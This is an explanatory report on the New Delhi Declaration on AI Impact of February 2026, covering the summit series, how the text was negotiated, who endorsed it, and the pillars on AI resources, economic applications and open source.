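# The New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact and its seven pillars

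## What is the New Delhi Declaration?

The New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact is a short international statement on artificial intelligence that India released on 21 February 2026, at the end of the India AI Impact Summit. Eighty-eight countries and international organisations endorsed it that day, and the list has since grown to 92, including the United States, China and Russia. The endorsers hold that AI fulfils its promise only if all of humanity shares in the benefits. They also acknowledge a series of voluntary projects meant to help, including a shared collection of tools for making AI trustworthy and guidance on retraining workers.

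The declaration is non-binding. The governments behind it stated a political intention but took on no duty under international law, and none of them signed it as they would a treaty. The countries and organisations on the list are therefore correctly called "endorsers", though some news reports, such as IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), call them "signatories".

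The full text, on the website of India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has fewer than a thousand words, excluding the list of endorsers. Its formal heading is "AI Impact Summit Declaration", but Indian officials and the press call it the "New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact". Two other texts share the name "New Delhi Declaration". The leaders of the G20, the forum of large economies, adopted one in September 2023. The other came from the September 2026 summit of BRICS, the group of emerging powers that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa.

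The declaration came out late on Saturday 21 February 2026, though many people had expected it on the Friday (Nolan, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, Fortune, 2026). The summit had opened on Monday 16 February, and the organisers had planned for it to end on Friday the 20th, but they kept the exhibition open a day longer. According to the preamble, the participants "gathered in New Delhi" on Thursday the 19th, when heads of state and government held their plenary. The copy from India's embassy in Serbia has 18–19 February at the top (Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026). *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), published by the public broadcaster's News On AIR at 9:15 pm on the Saturday, put the end of the summit on the previous day.

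### The summits before it

The New Delhi summit was the fourth in a series of global AI summits. The British government hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the talks centred on the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. The main concerns were that people would misuse these models, for example to develop chemical or biological weapons, and that humans would lose control of them.

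South Korea and Britain jointly led the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen technology companies made voluntary safety commitments there, and the hosts added innovation and inclusion to the agenda.

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, chaired the third summit in Paris in February 2025. They put much more emphasis on AI's economic promise than the earlier summits had. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to endorse the closing declaration, usually known as the Paris statement.

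India had already co-chaired one summit when it hosted the next, which was the first in the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Participation had also grown, from 27 countries in 2023 to more than a hundred in 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Switzerland will host the 2027 summit, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

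### Why "impact"

The first summit had "safety" in its title, the third "action" and the fourth "impact". S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, which organised the fourth summit, explained the choice two months beforehand in an interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank. In the transcript, *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan* (2025), Krishnan recalled Modi's repeated advice to look at AI with a positive outlook and without fear. The organisers had therefore tried to "move away from the emphasis on safety" and towards what AI could do for human development. Krishnan also spoke of containing AI's negative impacts while magnifying the positive ones.

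The slogan rests on an argument about development. Krishnan thinks AI may be the only chance many poorer countries have to "leapfrog", or skip stages that richer countries went through, as some did by adopting mobile phones without first building landline networks. A country with too few doctors, for instance, could give the ones it has AI diagnostic tools to help them get better results. Krishnan also thinks India has less to fear from AI than the West does, because AI threatens white-collar work first and a smaller share of Indian jobs are white-collar. Public opinion is consistent with this account, though it hardly proves it. The interviewer, Gregory Allen, cited an October 2025 Pew survey in which 19% of Indians were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 50% of Americans.

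IndiaAI's *About the Summit*, a page from the Indian government's AI programme, gives a second reason. It lists earlier international texts on AI, including the G20's AI principles and an African declaration, and describes a persistent gap between such aspirations and "the reality on the ground". A few countries and companies still hold most of the resources. The summit was meant to move the world "from high-level political statements to demonstrable impact". This is an awkward standard for the declaration, since it is itself a high-level political statement, and it makes what happens to the projects named in the text a fair measure of the whole exercise.

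Critics saw the change of theme as a retreat. Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, that the original vision of a safety summit had "diluted over time". They largely agree on the facts with Krishnan, who described the move away from safety as deliberate, but they disagree about whether it was a loss. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, worried more about delivery. It compared India's task to the three-body problem in physics, with political momentum, agreement among the parties and work on the ground as the three bodies, and warned that many initiatives fail when consensus has to turn into real commitments.

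### Sutras, chakras and working groups

India organised the summit around two sets of themes and gave both Sanskrit names. One set consists of three sutras: People, Planet and Progress. "Sutra" literally means "thread" and, by extension, a concise guiding saying. People covers AI that respects rights, dignity and cultural diversity. Planet covers the energy and materials that AI uses and its use against climate change. Progress covers growth in which poorer countries share.

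The seven chakras were the working themes. The word means "wheel", and MP-IDSA's *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, a survey from a New Delhi defence think tank, traces the borrowing to the seven energy centres of the body in Indian philosophy, which a person must bring into harmony to be well. In the declaration "pillar" stands beside "chakra" as its translation. Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a government briefing from two weeks before publication, sets out what each was for:

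- Human Capital: training, and help for workers whose jobs change.
- Inclusion for Social Empowerment: AI designed from the start for diverse communities.
- Safe and Trusted AI: transparency, accountability and shared safeguards.
- Science: faster research and more collaboration between countries.
- Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency: systems that use fewer resources.
- Democratizing AI Resources: fairer access to the basic ingredients of AI. These include data and compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips in data centres) needed to train and run models.
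- AI for Economic Growth and Social Good, which the briefing calls "Economic Development": productivity and better public services.

Each chakra had a working group with an Indian chair and at least one foreign co-chair. According to the Press Information Bureau, more than a hundred countries engaged with the groups. Four of the seven Indian chairs were the top civil servants of a ministry or department, such as the secretary of the power ministry, who led the group on efficiency. The head of data science and AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras led the group on safe and trusted AI. MP-IDSA names 13 foreign co-chairs, but Krishnan had spoken of about 14, so the list may be missing one.

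The groups matter because of the documents they wrote. Krishnan expected the summit to produce a leaders' declaration and separate expert documents on the seven themes. The declaration links the two, and it is brief partly because any substance is mostly in the documents and platforms it refers to.

### How the text is built

The declaration has a preamble, seven sections named after the pillars, a conclusion and the list of endorsers.

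The preamble opens with a motto in Devanagari script, "Sarvajan Hitaya, Sarvajan Sukhaya", which the official text translates as "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". The motto adapts an older saying, associated mainly with the Buddha, about the welfare and happiness of the many (*bahujana*). It replaces "the many" with "all people" (*sarvajan*), which suits a text about sharing benefits universally. The rest of the preamble calls for more international cooperation along the seven pillars, provided that this work complements existing initiatives and respects national sovereignty.

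The first pillar, on access to AI resources, opens with a second motto, "Vasudhaiva Kutumbakam" ("the world is one family"), which comes from the Maha Upanishad, a Hindu scripture. India had already used it as the motto of its 2023 G20 summit. In the declaration, it introduces the idea that every country should be able to develop and use AI for its own citizens.

All seven pillars follow nearly the same plan. One paragraph explains why the theme matters, and the next refers to one or more voluntary documents or platforms. The table lists the pillars in the declaration's order, with the co-chairs that MP-IDSA names for the corresponding working groups.

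| Pillar | Document or platform | What it is | Foreign co-chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI Resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Framework on access to basic AI resources | Egypt, Kenya |
| Economic Growth and Social Good | Global AI Impact Commons | Platform for sharing and copying successful uses of AI | Indonesia, Netherlands |
| Secure and Trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, with a guidance note | Collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice for trustworthy AI | Brazil, Japan |
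| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Link between research institutions that pool AI capacity | Canada, Singapore |
| Access for Social Empowerment | A platform without a name | Exchange of lessons on AI for social empowerment | Nigeria, Switzerland |
| Human Capital | Guiding principles for reskilling; playbook on AI workforce development | Guidance on training and retraining | Philippines, Rwanda |
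| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | Guiding principles on resilient, innovative and efficient AI; playbook on resilient AI infrastructure | Guidance on durable AI that needs less energy | France |

The Trusted AI Commons is for people who want to test or secure an AI system, while the Global AI Impact Commons is for people who want to find an AI application that has worked elsewhere and might copy it.

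All seven pillars use the word "voluntary." In six of them, the endorsers "take note of" something, a phrase diplomats use to acknowledge that a document exists without approving it or promising to follow it. In the security pillar, they instead "recognize the development of" the Trusted AI Commons, which is slightly warmer wording but still doesn't commit them to anything.

The names of two pillars changed between the planning stage and the final text. "Safe and Trusted AI" became "Secure and Trusted AI", and "Inclusion for Social Empowerment" became "Access for Social Empowerment". The preamble keeps the order used on the host's website, with human capital first and AI resources and economic growth last, but the body of the text moves those last two to the front and human capital to sixth place. The new order fits the development argument that Krishnan made for the summit, although it could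 equally be an accident of drafting.

In the two-paragraph conclusion, the endorsers look forward to turning their aspirations into "concrete actions for the three Sutras". The declaration never names the Sutras, which are People, Planet and Progress, so readers need another source to identify them.

The declaration was one of a dozen documents to come out of the summit. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* page lists it with several of the papers in the table and an "Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI", which is probably the unnamed platform in the fifth pillar. Other titles on the page, on child safety, climate and human flourishing, have no counterpart in the declaration. The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which came from companies, have no counterpart there either. Nolan reported that the firms that joined promised to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their AI systems,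 and to test those systems better in languages and cultures that developers have neglected.

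## How was the text agreed, and who endorsed it?

India negotiated the declaration in private. On Friday 20 February, the day before its release, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, still declined to tell reporters what was in it. The best record of the drafting comes from the European Union, whose fixed internal procedure for joining such statements produces dated papers, several of which are now public. They show that, apart from a few spelling and grammar errors, the wording was final by 10 February, well before the summit.

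### The EU's paper trail

The European Commission, the EU's executive, first tells the member states that it intends to join the talks and later asks them to approve the result. The first step dates from 15 January, according to the date on *Commission’s intention to enter into discussions* (2026), a document from the Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments meet. Its title refers to "a statement or declaration" and "possible related documents". This loose wording suggests that the Commission did not yet have a text.

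The Council of the European Union's *Notice of meeting and provisional agenda* (2026) lists the summit as an item for the 22 January meeting of a working party of national officials who deal with telecoms and digital policy. The summit was also on the Council's agenda for 29 January. The first agenda for 5 February listed it with a document "to follow", but the revised agenda, issued the day before the meeting, left it out. The Council had meanwhile listed it as a "possible" item for 10 February. A revised draft went out to the delegations that day, so the officials had probably been waiting for it.

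That draft is in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a paper with restricted circulation. It has the preamble, all seven pillars and the conclusion, and lacks only the endorsers. Their number is blank, and the list at the end has "A", "B" and "C" in place of names.

Three days later, the Council of the European Union's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) put the text forward for approval with its wording unchanged, including the typing errors. The Council then referred the matter to the member states' deputy ambassadors for 18 February, planning to settle it by written procedure (by correspondence). On 20 February, the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) announced that Henna Virkkunen, one of the Commission's vice-presidents, would endorse the declaration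 for the EU.

### What changed before 10 February

The February draft is marked "revised", which implies an earlier version, but none appears to be public. The only available evidence of what the negotiators argued about comes from two outside accounts and traces in the text.

The EU was uneasy about "implied commitments" in the draft declaration, according to *How India's AI summit prompted EU unease over new governance structures* (Bertuzzi, 2026), a report for the regulatory news service MLex. The EU also thought that the new bodies India was proposing would largely duplicate the work of the United Nations. Bertuzzi expected the EU to sign anyway, to avoid tension with an important trade partner, but not to back the new initiatives.

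The text of 10 February seems to answer both complaints. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and its preamble promises work that complements "existing international and other initiatives". This is suggestive at most, because without the earlier draft an outsider can't tell whether those phrases were concessions to Brussels or were there from the start.

The second account is *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a briefing by DGA Group, a firm that advises companies on government affairs. According to DGA Group, negotiators renamed a proposed "AI Safety Commons" the "Trusted AI Commons". DGA Group also notes that the word "inclusivity", central to Modi's summit speech, is absent from the final text. It thinks some provisions were softened "under external pressure", but does not name the governments responsible.

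The draft of 10 February already uses the new name for the commons, so if DGA Group is right, the negotiators made that change in the first weeks of the talks. The point about "inclusivity" is weaker by itself, because the word could be missing without anyone having removed it. The two renamed pillars give it some support. In December 2025 the Press Information Bureau (2025) still used "Safe" and "Inclusion" in the working groups' names, but the February draft has "Secure" and "Access".

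India never renamed the groups themselves. The Government of India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a paper that it sent in April to the council of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, still uses the old names. So "safe" and "inclusion" remain in documents that India wrote alone, but neither word appears in any form in the declaration, the one document that needed other governments' agreement. That is decent circumstantial evidence that somebody objected to the words, though it doesn't show who.

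### Why the text came out a day late

Participants already knew the declaration's wording by the week of the summit. On Thursday 19 February, ITU head Doreen Bogdan-Martin quoted the opening sentence of what she called the "Delhi Declaration" in remarks prepared for a leaders' working lunch (*Remarks to the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). The European Commission quoted the same sentence in its announcement on Friday. That evening, MLex's *India AI summit declaration calls for democratizing AI resources, trustworthy tech* (2026) summarised a draft that the news service had obtained.

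India still held back the official version. Vaishnaw told reporters on Friday that there was "huge consensus" on the text and that the government was "just trying to maximise the number" of signatories, according to *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026), an AFP report published by eNCA. He said more than 70 had signed up so far and hoped the figure would pass 80. *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026), published in Time, put the number at 70 or more and reported that the minister had promised a final draft and a full list for Saturday.

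On Saturday afternoon AFP was still waiting for the final statement, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026). The declaration must have been released soon afterwards, because Lokmat Times' *88 countries, international organisations endorse New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) is time-stamped 4:45 pm in India. An hour later, Bhavsar's (2026) *AI Impact Summit 2026* published the full text on the website of the Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper. The release was therefore somewhat earlier in the day than Nolan's "late on Saturday" suggests.

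When a summit statement is late, the natural suspicion is that the diplomats are still fighting over the words. Here the suspicion can be tested, because the drafts of 10 and 13 February can be laid beside the text that India's Ministry of External Affairs published. These are all the differences:

| Where | Drafts of 10 and 13 February | Published text |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | "participants from (number) countries*" | "participants from countries" |
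| Preamble | "centered around" | "centred around" |
| Preamble | "In complimentarily with" | "In complementarity with" |
| Preamble | "we will work to fostering" | "we will work to foster" |
| Science pillar | "institutions in order to" | "institutions, in order to" |
| List of endorsers | "Endorsing countries" | "Endorsing countries/international organizations" |

None of these changes affects what the endorsers agreed to. The first leaves the preamble without a number, so India could keep adding names without changing the text. The published version still has a grammatical error, "Wide-scale adoption of AI and AI-based applications hold unprecedented potential", which Bhavsar's version corrects to "holds". Both drafts have "New Delhi 18-19 February 2026" at the top, which explains the odd date on the Belgrade embassy's copy.

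The EU's timetable supports the same conclusion. The member states were approving a particular text in the middle of that week, and the Commission would presumably have had to go back to them if the substance had changed on the Friday night.

A government could still have asked for an amendment on Friday, been refused, and then either endorsed the text unchanged or stayed away. The AFP report carried by eNCA mentions the difficulty of reaching a consensus, but its example is a speech in which Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, rejected "global governance of AI" altogether. None of the reports from that weekend describes a dispute over the declaration's wording.

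Vaishnaw's explanation is less reliable because he had the most to gain from it. Collecting more names sounds much better than being stuck. AFP later stated the same reason as fact, in a story Khaleej Times published as *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*, but added no evidence of its own.

The numbers fit the minister's account. If India had between 70 and 80 endorsers on Friday and 88 on Saturday, the extra day added between 8 and 18. The official reason is the most likely one, given these numbers and the unchanged text. There was bargaining over the wording, but all the evidence for it concerns the period before 10 February.

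### From 88 to 92

News reports give at least four different totals for the endorsers. Most of the differences are a matter of date.

The declaration had 88 endorsers on Saturday 21 February. The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) lists them as 86 countries and two international organisations, and Vaishnaw gave the same breakdown, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The two organisations are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that finances farming and rural projects in poorer countries.

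MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026) put the total at 89 in the early hours of Monday 23 February, London time, and DGA Group also uses 89. The next official figure was 91, up from 88, when the IT ministry announced that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined since the 21st. Greater Kashmir's *3 more countries join New Delhi declaration on AI Impact* (2026) dates the announcement to the same Monday, while IANS dates it to the Tuesday. The figure of 89 probably includes the first of the three to join, although the ministry did not give the order in which they joined.

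The foreign ministry's website lists 92 entries, comprising 90 countries, the EU and IFAD. India also used the figure of 92 in its paper to the ITU, dated 14 April. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, gave 91 in its issue for the second half of March. The last country may therefore have joined around the end of March, unless the magazine's figure came from an old press release.

It is harder to identify which country it was. The best available report of the 21 February list, ThePrint's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact adopted* (2026), names only 44 of the 86 countries, so a full comparison with the current list isn't possible. Excluding those 44, India and the three countries that the ministry announced leaves 42 candidates.

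Several publications got the arithmetic wrong, usually by treating every endorser as a country:

- Bhavsar's headline has "88 Countries", though the article underneath correctly adds international organisations.
- Digital Watch's *AI adoption and jobs debated at India summit* has "Ninety one countries", when the right number at that stage was 89 countries and two organisations.
- Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* has 89 countries and the EU. That makes 90, a total India never announced.
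- sunilabraham.pages.dev's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a reference page, has 88 countries plus the EU and IFAD, and so counts the two organisations twice.

The drafts may have contributed to this, since they titled the list "Endorsing countries" and India added the organisations only in the final version.

### Who is on the list

The declaration's endorsers span a wide political range. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes that the whole G7 and China endorsed it. Russia and Ukraine also endorsed it, four years into their war, as did Iran and Israel. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, a week after the release of the declaration that all three had endorsed.

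The American endorsement surprised many people, because the United States had refused to back the Paris statement a year earlier and Kratsios had spoken against global governance only the day before. China also endorsed the declaration, although Perrigo found the country "all but absent" from the summit, which fell in the week of the Chinese New Year. DGA Group also remarked on how few Chinese participants there were.

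India's attendance figures support this. India counted 20 heads of state or government, three deputy prime ministers and 41 ministerial delegations at the summit. Even if all 64 delegations came from endorsing countries, more than a quarter of the 90 countries on the list sent nobody of ministerial rank. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala endorsed the text after the summit, though its preamble still describes the participants as having gathered in New Delhi on 19 February.

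The list leans towards Europe, which is awkward for the first summit of the series in the Global South. The EU and all 27 of its members endorsed separately. With Britain, Norway, Switzerland, Russia and a handful of others, European states make up 36 of the 90 countries. Of Africa's 54 states, 12 endorsed: Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Seychelles and Tanzania. India's neighbours were better represented, with Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Maldives, Nepal and Sri Lanka all endorsing.

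Endorsers of the declaration also did not necessarily support the projects it mentions. The text uses the phrase "take note of" for these projects, which made it easy to endorse the declaration without backing them. DGA Group reports that the EU endorsed the declaration but not some of the accompanying documents, much as Bertuzzi had predicted. India collected separate endorsements for those documents and received far fewer. The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI has the support of 22 countries and international institutions, according to the Indian government's paper, and 23 countries support the guiding principles on reskilling. Roughly three in four endorsers of the declaration therefore stayed out of any given project.

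### Who is missing

Ninety countries endorsed the declaration, a little under half of the UN's 193 members. Many of those that did not are small, but the larger ones include Nigeria, South Africa, Pakistan, Turkey, Argentina and Vietnam. Pakistan and Nigeria are the fifth and sixth most populous countries. South Africa, Turkey and Argentina are the only three of the G20's 19 member countries that did not endorse, and South Africa is also the only one of the five countries BRICS is named after that did not. Malaysia, Thailand, Algeria and Ghana are also absent.

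Nigeria's absence from the endorsers is the strangest. According to the think tank MP-IDSA, Nigeria co-chaired the working group on inclusion, and the other twelve foreign co-chairs that MP-IDSA names all endorsed the declaration. India had also engaged with these countries before the summit. Its paper to the ITU lists Abuja, Buenos Aires and Hanoi, the capitals of Nigeria, Argentina and Vietnam, among the cities that hosted preparatory events.

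The reporting on the declaration doesn't establish motives for the absences, though Pakistan's long conflict with India and the Argentine government's dislike of multilateral statements are possible ones. The Times of India's *Delhi Declaration* called Pakistan's absence significant but did not explain it. The newspaper also wrote that Taiwan, the leading maker of advanced chips, appeared to have been left out because of the sensitivities of China, which has kept Taiwan out of other international forums. This is the newspaper's inference, and it does not cite an official who confirmed it.

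Four countries joined after the declaration's release, one of them apparently weeks later, so a government's absence in February did not necessarily mean it had refused. Some absences may have been due only to slow paperwork.

The endorsers also include few international organisations. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, gave one of the opening addresses, and Bogdan-Martin quoted the declaration approvingly over lunch, but neither the UN nor the ITU endorsed it. The African Union, a full member of the G20 since India's presidency in 2023, is not an endorser either. UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, backed one of the working groups' documents, the Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI, but not the declaration itself.

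## What do the pillars on AI resources, economic use and science offer?

India's tally of separate endorsements shows that few governments backed the projects in the declaration, but it doesn't measure the projects' quality. The first pillar is about sharing the resources needed to build AI, the second about sharing applications that already work somewhere, and the fourth about sharing research facilities. The second pillar had a public website by the spring of 2026.

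### The Charter and access to AI resources

Under its first pillar, the declaration calls digital infrastructure and affordable connectivity prerequisites for using AI. It also recognises the importance of making AI resources cheaper and easier to get, so that every country can "develop, adopt and deploy" AI for its citizens. Developing AI is the most ambitious of these aims, because a country that only wanted to use AI could rent it from a foreign company. Saurabh Garg, the senior civil servant who chaired the working group, said most of the countries it consulted wanted "agency in AI" as well as access to it.

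India has about 3% of the world's data-centre capacity but generates nearly 20% of the world's data, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the Carnegie Endowment's centre in New Delhi. The capacity figure covers all data centres, not only those for AI, and the shortage is worse in most other developing countries.

The pillar on AI resources offers the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. The declaration describes it as a voluntary framework to promote access to "foundational AI resources", support innovation that suits local needs and strengthen "resilient AI ecosystems". The IT ministry's summary, quoted in New Kerala's *91 Nations Unite Under New Delhi AI Declaration*, adds that the access should be affordable.

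All of this is to happen "while respecting national laws". Some countries require companies to keep certain data at home, and the United States controls exports of advanced chips. These laws stay in force, so the Charter can help countries share resources within the existing rules, but it can't change the rules on who may buy a chip or move a data set.

Garg explained how the sharing might work at a summit session on 20 February, recorded in Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026). The working group had proposed a platform called MAITRI, which is Hindi for "friendship" and also stands for Multi-Stakeholder AI for Trusted and Resilient Infrastructure. It would cover compute, data and models:

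- For compute, the aim is to get more use out of existing machines and to make access cheaper to arrange, wherever the user happens to be.
- The data sets would be ones that governments can release under their own laws.
- The models would be open-source.

Each country could take the parts it wanted and adapt them. MAITRI was still a proposal that day. Neither the declaration nor IndiaAI's list of summit outcomes mentions it, though it is the closest thing to a working mechanism under the first pillar.

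### How much compute would sharing take?

The pillars may offer very little. At the same session, Shikoh Gitau, a Kenyan computer scientist who runs a technology company, estimated that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU hours a year and has access to about 5% of that. A GPU hour is one hour's use of a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing.

Africa's 2.5 million GPU hours a year equal the output of about 285 GPUs running nonstop. India's shared national platform has 38,000 GPUs, according to ORF America's *Impact, Development, and Deployment*, and could do the same work in under three days.

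The estimate can't be right for all uses of AI, because if Africa has 5% of what it needs, the continent has the equivalent of only 14 chips. Gitau's index presumably covers only some users, such as researchers and start-ups. Even so, it suggests that a few willing donors could make a large difference to those users. Gitau was already negotiating with UNDP Italy, part of the UN's development agency, for 1.5 million GPU hours.

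Other speakers saw obstacles that extra chips wouldn't remove. Shaun Seow, who heads a network of Asian philanthropists, thought it impractical for countries as far apart as India and Indonesia to share compute, because signals take 50 to 100 milliseconds to travel between them. This seems overstated, because although the delay is a serious problem when splitting one training job between two countries, a researcher in Jakarta could send the whole job to Delhi and collect the result the next morning. Seow's other objection, that many countries require companies and agencies to process data within their borders, is harder to overcome. He suggested that buyers could instead negotiate together for lower prices from cloud companies.

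Martin Tisné, who was France's envoy for public interest AI at the Paris summit, warned of "white elephant" data centres that stand half empty because the country lacks suitable data, models or skilled people. Nigeria illustrates the risk. It ranked first in Gitau's index of demand for compute because it has many internet users and strong online commerce, but its power supply and institutions make it a difficult place to build.

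Vilas Dhar, the president of an American foundation that funds AI for public purposes, objected to the idea of "AI diffusion" and compared it to trickle-down economics, the belief that wealth at the top eventually reaches everyone else. He was criticizing the concept rather than the Charter, but the Charter has "diffusion" in its title. Whether the Charter deserves the comparison depends on whether countries get machines, data and skills of their own or only more chances to buy from others. MAITRI, as Garg described it, would at least aim to give countries their own.

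India's own programme shows what public funding can achieve. It offers the 38,000 GPUs at low rates, and at the summit Vaishnaw, the IT minister, announced plans for 20,000 more. Singh and colleagues cite a higher target of 100,000 by the end of 2026. However, the programme is national, and the declaration does not call on any country to give foreign users access to its GPUs.

The declaration doesn't provide any money either. At the summit, Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI to finance skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. According to *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a policy brief from the South Centre, a think tank that developing countries set up in Geneva, the idea came from a UN advisory body, and Guterres had included it in a 2025 report on voluntary financing. The report argued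 that the fund would help every country secure a minimum capacity in skills, compute, data and models.

That is close to the Charter's purpose, but with a stated cost, which is low by the industry's standards. Singh and colleagues put the AI investments announced around the summit at more than $200 billion. The Indian company Reliance accounted for $110 billion.

### How many endorsed the Charter?

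India's April paper to the ITU counted 22 countries and institutions. CPPR, a think tank in Kochi, India, also counts 22 but describes them all as countries. A collection by Singh and colleagues, published in April by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), counts 25 "countries and international organizations."

Most likely, the Charter gained a few late endorsers, as the declaration did, and India's paper used a slightly old figure. But the figure of 25 could include a counting error, since one essay in the same collection counts the EU and IFAD twice in its total for the declaration. A list of the Charter's endorsers would settle the matter, but neither CPPR nor the Carnegie collection gives one.

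### The Global AI Impact Commons

In the second pillar, the endorsers describe AI's "unprecedented potential" for economic and social development and ways to spread it, but they name no problem. IndiaAI does name one on the working group's page, *AI for Economic Growth & Social Good Working Group*, and calls it the "pilot-to-scale" gap. For example, a hospital may test an AI tool successfully, but the tool never spreads, perhaps because it doesn't work with other hospitals' computer systems, or those hospitals lack trained staff, or nobody there has heard of it. Singh and colleagues call this "pilot purgatory".

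The Global AI Impact Commons mainly addresses the lack of information. It is an online collection of "impact stories", accounts of AI tools that have already helped a specific group, such as farmers, students or patients. Before the summit, the Indian government already wanted to promote a "Global AI Commons" of uses in education, health and agriculture, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The Indian chair of the working group that produced the Commons came from NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank.

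Every entry follows the same format, which sets out the tool's main results, partners and measures of impact. It also covers how far the tool could be copied or adapted, and the technology, money and staff needed for a successful rollout. A health ministry could use the entries to compare two diagnostic tools built on the same technology and ask why one did better.

Singh and colleagues give the example of Adalat AI, an Indian non-profit whose software transcribes court proceedings (*adalat* is Hindi for "court"). They attribute the tool's promise in Africa to its modest resource needs and to the common-law history India shares with many African countries. One of these is Kenya, which, like India, inherited its legal system from Britain. A Kenyan judiciary official who wants to reduce a backlog of cases can therefore expect the software to be affordable and to suit the way Kenyan trials work.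 The next step would be to test how well it transcribes Swahili and Kenyan English.

Senegal and Mozambique took their legal systems from France and Portugal, so India's experience is a poorer guide for their officials.

Singh and colleagues report that pilots of Adalat AI, the showcase for replication, are already under way in Africa. This is encouraging for the tool but is weak evidence about the Commons, because they don't credit the Commons with bringing the pilots about. Adalat AI had also not yet been replicated at scale, and they write that promising tools get stuck at the pilot stage.

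### Will anyone use it?

Shruti Mittal and Nidhi Singh's Carnegie essay on the Commons is sympathetic but non-committal. They think the main difficulty will be maintenance. Someone has to check new submissions, update old entries and keep the categories consistent as the technology changes. The Commons will need a permanent institution and stable funding for this, which suggests that it had neither in April. Without them, Mittal and Singh expect the Commons to become an unreliable archive. The introduction to the collection raises the possibility that it will join a long list of "well-intentioned but underutilized" international projects.

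Mittal and Singh also want the Commons to include tools that missed their goals, harmed users or closed down. This would make it much more useful. If ten hospitals try a tool and it works in one, a collection of successes would include only that one. A reader would learn that the tool can work, but not how likely it is to. Developers have little reason to submit their failures, so the curators would have to look for them.

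The case for the Commons is still reasonable. Health services and courts in poorer countries face similar problems, and a description of what a rollout cost is cheap to produce and could save another government an expensive mistake. But governments may not consult it. A purchase or rollout that a government traced back to an entry would be better evidence of use than the number of entries.

### Open source, "where appropriate"

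The second pillar also contains the declaration's only mention of open source. Anyone may read, change and reuse the code of open-source software. The idea is more complicated for AI, because a model also depends on its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its training data. Many developers release the weights but not the data.

According to the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, "Open-source AI applications and other accessible AI approaches, where appropriate", along with the spread of AI use cases, "can contribute" to making AI systems easier to scale up, copy and adapt. "Where appropriate" is a common diplomatic qualifier that lets each government judge when openness is a good idea, so a country whose companies keep all their models closed can endorse the sentence without contradiction.

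The qualifier applies to open source but not to the "wide-scale diffusion of AI use cases" that comes next in the sentence, so the endorsers support diffusion unconditionally. "Other accessible AI approaches" loosens the wording further, since a cheap subscription to a closed model is arguably accessible too.

Governments have legitimate reasons to hesitate over open-weight models. Once a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. Some endorsers also have commercial reasons, because they are home to companies that sell closed models.

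### The digital-commons critique

Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026) welcome the mention of open source but expect little from it in their Tech Policy Press article, *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means*. Ávila leads the Open Knowledge Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for open data, and Chandrasekhar works with it. They think the declaration is symbolic at best, and at worst encourages "openwashing", in which talk of openness makes a closed and concentrated industry look public-spirited.

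They start from the fact that AI companies already rely heavily on things other people share for free, including software libraries, Wikipedia and much of the open web. They cite one estimate that open-source software is worth $8.8 trillion to its users, and that firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software without it. Volunteers maintain much of this material, while the largest companies invest in data centres and products such as chatbots, and use the shared layers in between for free. Tisné said in New Delhi that the best-known open-source projects attract corporate funding, but that volunteers still maintain many of the smaller components those projects depend on.

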